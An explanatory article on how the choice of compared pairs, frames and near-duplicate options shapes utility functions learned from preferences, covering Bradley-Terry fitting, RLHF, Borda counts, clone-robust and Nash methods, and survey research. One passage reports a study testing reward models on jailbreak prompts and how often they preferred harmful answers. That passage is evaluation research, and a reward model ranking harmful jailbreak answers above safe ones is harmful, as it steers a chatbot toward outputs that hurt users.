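# Sampling bias in learning preferences from choices

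## What does learning preferences from choices involve?

Learning preferences from choices means inferring what people want from what they choose. Economists do this with shopping records, and AI developers do it with people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers is better. The learner, who may be a statistician or a computer program, collects some choices, assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and fits a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. Nobody can collect every choice a person might make, so the learner works from a sample. The sample matters mainly because people don't always choose what they prefer, and they make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Two learners who ask the same person different questions can therefore arrive at different utility functions.

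### Utility functions

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from behaviour, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A, and as long as her tastes stay the same she should never buy B when she can afford A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite record of prices and purchases that passes a slightly more elaborate version of this test fits some utility function, and he showed how to construct one. But the test only checks consistency. A shopper who takes whatever is at eye level, in a shop that never rearranges its shelves, can pass it, and the utility function built from her receipts will represent the effect of shelf height as a preference for the products themselves.

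Afriat's kind of utility function ranks baskets without measuring how much better one is than another. To measure that, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned to choices between lotteries in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, ties allowed. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

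Under the remaining axiom, independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero. Expected utility guarantees this, since C adds the same amount to both sides. Alex Mennen gave an example of a violation in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong. A diner who can have ice cream or cake asks for ice cream. The waiter then remembers that there is a 50% chance the kitchen has run out of both, and offers to check. The diner replies, "In that case, I'll have cake." The switch is odd because the order makes no difference if the kitchen has run out, and the diner faces the same two desserts as before if it hasn't.

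Another commenter gave a different dessert example, in which the diner switches from ice cream to cake on hearing that there is also fruit. Mennen pointed out that this breaks a separate condition, usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not change how a person ranks the existing options. Both conditions are called independence, and people break both. The condition in the fruit example matters for the statistics that follow.

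### From utilities to probabilities

Ask someone the same question ten times and the answers may not all agree. A learner therefore needs a choice model, a rule that turns utilities into probabilities of choosing. For choices between two things the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal u(A) − u(B). If the utilities are equal, each option has a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives the option with higher utility a probability of about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Adding ten to every utility changes no predictions because only the gaps matter.

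Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players, and note that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. They also collect more than a dozen ways to derive it. One of these, from I. J. Good in 1955, assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If someone picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at odds of 2 to 1, then they must pick A over C at odds of 6 to 1. This lets a learner predict the choice between A and C without asking about it. But the assumption is a strong claim about people, and answers about A against B and B against C can't test it.

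Learners mostly find the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. If a person takes tea over coffee 73 times out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two utilities is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. With thousands of options, a computer adjusts all the numbers together until no further change makes the record more probable. An option that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting utility, because a higher number always fits slightly better. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact requirement for a finite best fit: however the options are split into two groups, each group must contain an option that someone chose over a member of the other.

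The model may not describe how anyone actually chooses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of Bradley-Terry: that preferences are transitive, that a single number per option captures them, that only the difference between two numbers affects the choice, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford's course materials, also lists the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in the fruit story, and gives the example of a reviewer who violates it by finding a paper mediocre after reading an exceptional one. Statisticians call a choice model misspecified when no setting of its parameters makes it true of the person.

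### Watching behaviour and asking for comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a utility function used to score the behaviour of a machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function for which given behaviour is optimal. They found that too many reward functions qualify. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring reward functions that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it adds no information about the person. Later methods dropped the requirement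 of perfect behaviour, but they still need some assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most of them use one of three standard assumptions, all of which treat the person as optimal apart from some noise and will be wrong in most real situations.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people directly which outputs they prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two steps: developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of an AI system's outputs, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) presented an early version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long,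 of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, the contractor picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said that the two could not be compared, which took three to five seconds on average. The team added up the predicted reward over each clip and fitted it with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers now apply the method to language models by having people compare two answers to the same prompt. They still use the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the basis of the most common way to fit a reward.

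### Noise, bias and underlying preferences

Noise, or unsystematic variation, is one of two things that can make a choice a poor guide to a preference. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people make slips, such as clicking on the wrong clip, even when one clip is far better than the other. So they assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which means the better clip wins at most 95% of the time, however large the gap between the two. Leaving out this assumption would have done limited damage, since a true gap of 3 would have been estimated at about 2.3, with the better clip still ahead. Random slips don't favour either clip, and more repetitions bring the share of wins closer to its true value.

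Bias is a systematic gap between what a person chooses and what they prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose labellers pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73 times in 100. The fitted model then scores the wrong answer one point higher, and a hundred thousand more labels would make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias. In the data, these errors look the same as the choices of someone who really does prefer confident wrong answers.

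Calling a labeller biased requires a standard, other than the choice itself, for what the labeller "really" prefers. If preference means whatever people choose, as in a strict reading of revealed preference, bias is impossible by definition. The underlying preference that a learner is meant to recover is what the person would want under some stated condition, and writers on the subject mostly use one of three conditions.

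- **Informed choice:** what the person would choose if they knew the relevant facts. The labeller, told that the confident answer is wrong, would presumably mark it down.
- **Reflective choice:** what the person would choose after thinking it over, with time and attention to spare. A labeller who judged an answer in four seconds might judge it differently in ten minutes.
- **Choice that is consistent across frames:** what the person chooses however someone presents the options. A frame is a feature of the presentation that shouldn't matter to what is preferred, such as which answer stands on the left. If swapping the answers round reverses the choice, this standard gives no verdict on that pair.

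A choice can meet one of these standards and fail another. A labeller who doesn't know that a confident answer is wrong will pick it whether it appears on the left or the right, and will still pick it after ten minutes' thought without new information. That choice is consistent across frames, and perhaps reflective, but it isn't informed. The standard a learner adopts therefore affects which choices count as mistakes and what a good sample would look like.

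### What gets sampled

A learner's data are a sample in more than one respect. One is the query distribution, which is how often the person compared each pair of options. Somebody or something always sets it. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the pairs came from the behavior of the partly trained system. A program fitted several reward functions to the data collected so far and sent the contractors the pairs on which those functions disagreed most. Pairs that a contractor called incomparable were left out of the data, so the reward was fitted only to comparisons that people felt able to make.

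There are also the occasions on which the learner observes behaviour. The Stanford materials imagine a conference with 5,000 reviewers, where a program learns from past reviews how to help people write new ones. One reviewer writes 800 words per review and another writes 400, and it is tempting to conclude that the first is more thorough. But the first is a senior professor with a light teaching load, and the second is a postdoc with a 60-hour week who writes reviews at midnight. In symbols,

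$$P(B \mid M, C) \neq P(B \mid M)$$

where B is the behaviour, M the person's expertise and preferences, and C the context, such as fatigue or time pressure. The chance of a long review given the reviewer's mind and circumstances differs from the chance given the mind alone. If the program's data hold the reviews without the hour or the workload, those are hidden context: they affect the choice and the learner can't see them. A program that had only ever observed the postdoc at midnight would learn what a tired person does.

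The sample also depends on which people are consulted. In the same example, a program that most often consults the most productive reviewers ends up good at helping senior researchers and poor at helping junior ones. This raises issues of fairness, about whose preferences should count and for how much, which have a large literature. The sampling problem discussed here mainly concerns the choice of questions and occasions, and would arise even if there were only one person to learn from.

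### Armstrong and Mennen on sampling

Mennen's dessert example came up in an argument about Armstrong's post, which proposed ranking plans of action by their median outcome instead of their expected utility. That breaks the independence axiom, which Armstrong thought mattered little for someone who chooses one overall plan and sticks to it, but Mennen thought it mattered a good deal. They then argued about where utility functions come from. Armstrong wrote that humans don't have them, so somebody will have to construct them, and the construction will almost certainly depend on facts about the world. Mennen replied that anyone whose preferences vary with the options on offer can hardly claim to have preferences among outcomes, as opposed to tendencies to make certain choices. Armstrong accepted the distinction at the extremes, where somebody who always turns left at a junction has a tendency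 and a perfect reasoner with a complete ranking of possible worlds has preferences. He placed real people somewhere between the two, and thought it fair to say that they have preferences which they pursue badly.

When Mennen asked how anyone would construct a utility function, Armstrong pointed to inverse reinforcement learning and, more broadly, to fitting a utility function to people's decisions and their answers to hypothetical questions. Mennen doubted that this could cover extreme outcomes, which people may not understand well enough to judge. Armstrong argued that the algorithm learns only from the particular problems someone gives it, and that its programmers also adjust it to remove "errors", by which he meant results that clash with their own picture of what preferences should look like. He concluded that other problems, or programmers with other intuitions, would almost certainly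 produce a somewhat different utility function.

Mennen agreed that the result would depend on how the data points were sampled. He called this "somewhat of a defect" unless someone could make a good case that a particular way of sampling is best for revealing underlying preferences and ignoring biases.

Neither of them offered a proof or an experiment, and Armstrong's "almost certainly" covers two sources of difference between estimates. The first is chance. Any two small samples give somewhat different estimates, just as two opinion polls do, and that difference shrinks as the data grow. If a person really did choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, it would shrink to nothing, because with unlimited answers any set of questions that links all the options together would yield the same utility gaps. The second source is a misspecified model, and Armstrong's point has force only in this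 case. Later work proved that the difference can then persist even with unlimited data. His remark about the programmers raises a separate question, who decides what counts as an error, which collecting more choices doesn't help settle.

Mennen also noted that even if a utility function depends on which questions the learner sampled, it need not depend on which options exist in the world, unless knowledge of what is available guides the sampling. An experimenter can keep the two separate by asking hypothetical questions, but a learner that only observes people's everyday choices can't, because it sees only choices between available options. In a town without a railway, for example, records of people's journeys don't show whether they would choose the train over the car.

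## Why does the fitted utility depend on which pairs are compared?

An online bank offers three savings plans, A, B and C, and a learner is used to infer which one a customer prefers. On 60% of her visits the page marks A "recommended", and she picks A over either of the others. On the other 40% it prints a warning about fees beside A, although all three plans charge the same fees, and she picks either of the others over A. Between B and C she picks B nine times in ten, whichever version of the page she gets. The label and the warning are a frame, which the learner's data leave out. The data show only that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60%, and B beats C 90%.

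No Bradley-Terry utilities produce those three figures together. Under that model odds multiply along a chain, so someone who picks A over B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B over C at odds of 9 to 1 must pick A over C at odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. The customer does it 60% of the time. A learner who fits the model to all three pairs anyway will get some of them wrong, and the query distribution determines which ones. These are the best-fitting utilities under five query distributions, with unlimited data and C's utility set to zero:

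| Pairs the learner asks about | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |
| All three, with A–B three times as often as each other pair | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 2.60 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Only A–C and B–C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

The learners in the bottom three rows fit their data perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal a problem. One puts A first and one puts B far ahead of A. The last gives B and C equal utility, although they are the only pair the frame doesn't affect and the only pair on which the customer has a clear preference. Armstrong's claim that other questions would produce a different utility function is correct here, even with a single customer and no sampling error.

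### How frequencies act as weights

Write p_ij for the share of comparisons between i and j that i wins, and w_ij for the share of all comparisons that are between i and j. With unlimited data, fitting by maximum likelihood means maximising

$$\ell(u)=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big[\,p_{ij}\log\sigma(u_i-u_j)+(1-p_{ij})\log\sigma(u_j-u_i)\Big]$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of t. The person determines the p's and the query distribution determines the w's.

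Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrote this expression to show that, up to a constant, maximising it means minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. This divergence measures how badly one probability predicts events that occur with another probability, and it is zero only if the two are equal.

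If the customer's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, some utility function would bring every divergence to zero and so fit best under any weights. The query distribution would then affect only precision. For example, 100 comparisons between two options whose utilities differ by 1 give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.23. If the utilities differ by 3, the standard error is about 0.47, because the weaker option wins too rarely to estimate the odds as precisely. The guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove covers only the pairs that appear in the data, so ranking all the options requires comparisons that link them all.

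If the model is misspecified, no utility function brings every divergence to zero, and a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another. Halbert White proved in 1982 that, as data accumulate, maximum likelihood with a false model converges to the version of the model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. For paired comparisons, this divergence gives the most weight to the pairs the learner asked about most often.

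Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives a simple rule for what the fit must satisfy. For every option i,

$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\sigma(u_i-u_j)$$

The left side is the option's actual wins and the right side is the wins that the fitted model predicts. So the model can be wrong about every pair, but its predicted total for each option must equal the actual total. When all pairs are equally common, an option with a higher utility has a higher predicted total, so the fitted ranking is the ranking by total wins. Plan A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and C's is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so B ranks first although A usually beats both of the others. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, A beats C 74% and B beats C 76%, instead of the true 60%, 60% and 90%.

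Now suppose the learner asks about A and B k times as often as about each other pair. A's total becomes 0.6k + 0.6 and B's becomes 0.4k + 0.9. The totals are equal at k = 1.5, and A's is higher for any larger k, even though nothing about the customer has changed.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the ranking by wins holds for any kind of hidden context, including moods, frames and differences between the people who chose. They define an option's Borda count as

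$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of options and p(a, b) is the probability of choosing a over b, averaged over the hidden context. It takes its name from an old voting rule that gives candidates points according to how many rivals each voter ranks below them. The theorem is that the fitted utility of a exceeds that of b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate adjustable utility for every option, and a small penalty on large utilities so that a solution always exists.

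Uniform sampling is the assumption that matters most here. In the bank example, Borda count puts B first, and so does the fit as long as the learner asks about all pairs equally often. If options enter the comparisons at different rates, independently of each other, the fit follows a weighted Borda count in which frequently sampled opponents count for more. If the learner chooses pairs in a more complicated way, options can face different sets of opponents, and ranking them by average success rate is no longer equivalent to fitting the model. The fitted utilities partly adjust for the strength of each option's opponents, but that adjustment relies on the same misspecified model.

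An option's expected utility is its utility averaged over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit ranks options by expected utility if the hidden context adds a random amount to each option's utility, drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. A customer whose passing whims make each plan look a little better or worse would satisfy this condition. The bank's frame doesn't, because it changes only A's utility.

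Without such a condition, no method can recover the ranking by expected utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons show which option was ahead on each occasion, but not by how much. Suppose the "recommended" label makes A look slightly better than B, while the warning makes it look far worse. B then has the higher expected utility. If the sizes of the two effects were reversed, A would have the higher expected utility. The customer picks A on 60% of her visits in both cases, so the learner's data are identical.

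Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so answers that mention it get a lower fitted utility. Suppose the information has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%. Its expected utility is +1.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons. Borda count measures an option's average percentile among the alternatives, so when an option is already near the top, a huge benefit adds little more to its score than a moderate one.

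They also ran a simulation in which expected utility and Borda count rank the options differently. Options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was its own value. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the option's value or zero, with equal probability. Expected utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The fitted utilities instead followed the Borda count, which drops sharply at 0.8. By the formula, an option at 0.8 has the same Borda count as one at 0.35.

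Whoever assembles the data can also introduce hidden context. In the same 2023 work, the team fitted reward functions to a public set of comparisons in which some labellers had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested these functions on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The function fitted only to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the function fitted only to the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for the one fitted to an even mixture. The team's own method, which estimated a spread of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of that spread, brought the figure down to 13% in the better of two versions. The method doesn't require a record of which instruction each labeller followed, but it still needs both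 kinds of comparison in the data.

### How far real choices depart from the model

The misfit matters only if people's choices depart from Bradley-Terry by more than chance. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a direct test for any set of comparisons. Bradley-Terry utilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons that starts and ends at the same option. The bank customer's loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

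Xing applied the idea to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, and found loops that were too far from zero to be sampling noise. No single score per model can reproduce those votes. Xing suggests this happens because labellers easily notice some differences, such as fluency or length, and miss others that take effort to check, such as a subtle error. A comparison can then come out near 50–50 either because two answers are about equally good or because their difference is hard to spot, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in utility.

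The consequences can be as bad as in the bank example. Xing constructs a case with three options where A is the best and the majority picks the better option in every pair, but the fit still ranks B above A. This happens because labellers are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C, so B's win over C looks much larger. The votes in Chatbot Arena don't establish that attention causes the loops there, since visitors with different tastes could produce the same loops. But the query distribution has the same effect whatever the cause.

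*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in sampling reverses the ranking of two responses. The example uses direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, but uses the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. Half of the population values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the method ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. The calculation assumes unlimited data and covers every pair, so neither more labels nor wider coverage would correct the error at 4%.

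That example is finely balanced, because people split almost evenly between the first two responses when comparing them directly. To check whether real survey data could also produce such reversals, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers, then calculated the Borda counts that comparisons would produce. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" came first, although each group ranked it second or third. When they shifted a fifth of the sampling weight between the options, a different answer came first. They picked this question from a larger set, and nobody made the paired comparisons, so the result shows that realistic disagreements can produce reversals, but not how common they are. They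 report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

### Near-duplicates

A learner can unintentionally change the query distribution by including nearly identical options. Suppose the bank relaunches plan B under a second name, and the customer picks between the two versions at random. With all pairs equally common, A now ties with each version of B, because A has 1.8 wins and each version of B has 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.8. If the bank adds a third version, A leads by 2.4 to 2.3. The copies give A more opponents that it usually beats, but they give each version of B opponents that it beats only half the time. Copies of C would have increased B's lead, because B beats C more often than A does.

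Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit has this weakness even when the added option is only approximately the same as an existing one. They point out that near-duplicates are likely in RLHF, where language models generate many of the answers and the people writing prompts can choose any topic they like. Their remedy is to give each option a weight and to fit

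$$\min_u\;-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x\succ y)\log\sigma(u(x)-u(y))+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,u(x)^2$$

where p(x ≻ y) is the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, and the last term is a penalty on large utilities. An option's weight is the fraction of the space of all possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option in the data. Near-duplicates share a neighbourhood, so they share its weight. In one illustration, three options sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth right next to one of the corners changes the other two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues proved that if people value similar options similarly, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the utilities that this method produces.

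Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance on the original data, but to those about art after near-copies were added. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards both times. The researchers describe this as a demonstration that the problem can occur and make no claim about how often it does. Real answers to such a plain prompt might be less sharply divided by topic.

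The method requires someone to define the space of possible answers and how to measure distance in it. For text, the team used a language model's numerical representation of each description. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may lie very close together in this representation, and two that make the same point in different styles may lie far apart. The fitted utility no longer depends on which answers happened to be generated, but it does depend on how distance is measured.

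### Worst cases

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a population can lose when a learner fits one utility function to everyone's comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 3 means the population could get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

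In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with gaps multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more decisively people choose. With β = 5, someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 at odds of about 148 to 1. If each person answers only one question, then with many options no method can guarantee a distortion below

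$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. Borda count, and so the standard fit, can do worse than this, but its distortion is never more than the square of this number, about 6.4.

Those limits apply when the trained system is free to choose any option. In practice, developers penalise a system for moving too far from how it behaved before this stage of training. With this penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and if the options in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit for a given β.

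A numerical version of their argument shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are three options and β is 5. For 97% of the population, a is worth 0.2, b is worth 0 and c is worth 1. The other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The average utility is 0.194 for a and 0.03 for b, and a beats b in 71% of direct comparisons. But if c appears about 150 times as often as a or b, almost every comparison involving a or b is against c. Option b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 3.2%, because the 3% prefer b to c. The fit therefore ranks b above a. This does no harm if the system can choose c. But if the original system almost never produced c, the penalty rules it out, and training pushes the system towards b, whose average utility is less than a sixth of a's.

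Gölz and colleagues note that copying c many times and sampling uniformly would have the same effect as oversampling it, so the clone problem and the frequency problem are the same problem. They also raise a concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by a Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their bounds show that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list. The bounds don't show that this has happened, and the users in a worst case may be nothing like the Arena's visitors.

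### Methods that don't depend on how often each pair appears

A learner can avoid the weights by summarising each pair's comparisons before combining the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback does this by using each pair's win rate to search for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time. As long as every pair appears often enough to estimate its win rate, appearing more often makes no difference. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method attains the lowest distortion in the formula above, whatever the distribution of comparison pairs and however strong the penalty is.

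*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the single utility function but changes how the learner fits it. The learner looks for utilities that agree with as many of the observed choices as possible, rather than utilities that match the choice probabilities. For each pair, this means siding with the majority. The paper proves that with unlimited data, the fitted utility ranks options by average utility, provided that people's differences from the average are symmetric. Roughly, for everyone who likes an option a certain amount more than average, someone else likes it that much less.

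The standard fit can fail even under that condition. Aouad and colleagues attribute the failure to the fit giving some people's choices more weight than others'. They show that when utilities are linear in an option's features, and under a particular assumption about how the compared options differ, the fit recovers an average of people's utilities that gives the most weight to the people whose answers are least predictable. Someone who feels strongly answers almost the same way every time, so she has little influence on the average. The same calculation would apply to one person's moods, and the moods in which she is surest of her choice would count least.

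A test of the sign estimator used "digital twins", language-model personas built to imitate real people, without imposing the symmetry condition. The standard fit disagreed with the population's true average preference on 12% of comparisons, while the sign estimator disagreed on 8%. The angle between the estimated and true utilities, treated as directions in the space of features, was 63 degrees with the standard fit and 41 with the sign estimator. This is a useful improvement, but the remaining error is large and the results come from simulated people.

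For the bank customer, both Nash learning and the sign estimator rank plan A first however often the learner asks about each pair, because A beats each of the others. The weighted fit of Procaccia and colleagues, with equal weights for the three distinct plans, ranks B first however many copies of B the bank creates. All three methods are stable under resampling but they don't all give the same answer, so stability is not enough to identify a preference. Another criterion is needed to decide which summary of the choices is right.

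Methods that follow majorities also depend on the circumstances in which the learner observes the customer. If the bank puts "recommended" beside A on 40% of visits instead of 60%, A loses to both of the other plans and these methods stop choosing it, even though the customer's tastes and her reactions to the label and the warning are the same. So even if a learner asks about every pair equally often, or makes the frequencies irrelevant, its results can still depend on which frames it sampled.

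### The case that standard RLHF is better than this suggests

RLHF has produced chatbots that people find helpful, even though its fitting procedure can reverse obvious preferences. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that the troubling results depend on a kind of data that developers rarely collect. Labels are expensive, so usually only one person judges each pair, and the recorded win rate is then either 0 or 1 rather than a fraction such as 0.6.

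Under that assumption, they prove that if one response beats every other response in the data, the standard fit ranks it first. If all the recorded choices agree with some complete ranking, the fit reproduces that ranking. When several people judge each pair, they propose fitting the model only to the majority's verdict on each pair. This orders responses by how many rivals each one beats, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. It would put the bank's plan A first with two wins, then B with one and C with none.

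The theorem assumes that every possible pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one label, which is a stricter condition than no pair being labeled twice. All pairs therefore have equal weight, and the query distribution can't vary. The theorem also concerns agreement with the recorded labels, and a single label can easily reflect the effect of a frame. If the learner asks the bank customer about each pair once, on separate visits, there's a 36% chance that A wins both of its comparisons and a 36% chance that B does. C wins both of its comparisons 4% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the answers form a loop with no winner. The fit ranks the winner first whenever there is one, but which plan wins depends on what the page looked like on the three visits.

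Applying the result to language models raises another difficulty. A chatbot's reward function has to score answers that nobody has labelled, so developers use a neural network that generalises from similar examples. Thousands of prompts may each contribute one label to what is in effect the same comparison, such as a confident answer against a hesitant one. To the extent that the network treats these prompts alike, it is again fitted to win rates such as 0.6 and 0.9, and again tends to rank by total wins. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling costs, and warn that it could disappear if developers start collecting several labels per pair. Their result weakens the inference from "the fit follows Borda count" to "the fit ignores majorities in practice", but it offers less reassurance about bias.

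### The same problem in survey research

Political scientists have encountered this dependence in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between two profiles, such as imaginary candidates for office described by age, sex, party and experience. Researchers set these attributes at random and usually report each one's average effect, such as how much military service raises a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other attributes.

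Brandon de la Cuesta, Naoki Egami and Kosuke Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, pointed out that this average depends on the distribution of profiles. Suppose military service adds 20 percentage points for a candidate from one party and nothing for a candidate from the other. The average effect is 10 points if the experiment draws both parties equally often, but 16 if 80% of the profiles come from the first party. Most experiments draw every attribute value equally often, which produces many combinations that are rare among real politicians. De la Cuesta and colleagues showed with real data that the estimated effects can change substantially when researchers average over a more realistic distribution.

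Each of these averages correctly measures how much military service helps among profiles of a given kind, whereas the Bradley-Terry utilities come from a false model. A researcher goes wrong only by reporting one average as if it were the other. De la Cuesta and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide which profiles they care about, then draw profiles from that distribution or reweight the results to match it.

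A learner fitting a utility function can use this idea by matching the query distribution to the choices the function will later guide. If an adviser will only recommend A or B, a learner who asks mostly about A and B at least gets that pair's win rate approximately right. This gives Mennen a reason to favour one way of sampling over another, but not quite the reason he asked for, because matching is meant to predict the person's choices accurately, not to correct any bias in them. It also treats the choice probabilities as fixed, but people may answer the same question differently depending on what else the learner has shown them.

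## Do people's choices shift with the range of options they are shown?

A £25 main course looks cheap on a menu where most dishes cost £40 and expensive on one where most cost £12. If people judge options this way, the query distribution changes their answers as well as the weight each answer gets in the fit. Reweighting the comparisons or taking the majority answer for each pair wouldn't correct the effect on the answers. Psychologists have studied the question mostly with gambles, and have mainly struggled to tell whether people's judgments changed or only the fitted model did.

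### Decision by sampling

In 2006 Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a theory they called decision by sampling. According to the theory, people have no fixed internal scale that turns money into value. They compare a sum with other sums that come to mind, count how often it comes out ahead, and treat the resulting fraction as its value. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, write this as

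$$s(x,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in Y}c(x,y)$$

where Y is the set of n sums in the person's mind, and c(x, y) is 1 if x compares favourably with y and 0 if it doesn't. Take a prize of $10. Someone who has $2, $5, $8 and $15 in mind values it at 3/4, because it beats three of the four. Someone who has $2, $15, $19 and $25 in mind values it at 1/4. This works like a Borda count, except that the average runs over the sums in a person's memory instead of the options in a learner's data.

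Judging by rank changes how people trade off money against something else, such as probability, but it never makes a smaller prize look better than a larger one. In a 2009 experiment, Stewart asked people to choose between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points. Some had just seen amounts spread from 25 to 150 points and probabilities packed between 30% and 40%. For them, 30% and 40% were the worst and best probabilities on offer, while 75 and 100 points were next to each other in the middle of the range. They preferred the 40% chance of 75 points. Others had seen amounts packed between 75 and 100 points and probabilities spread from 10% to 60%, and they preferred the 30% chance of 100 points.

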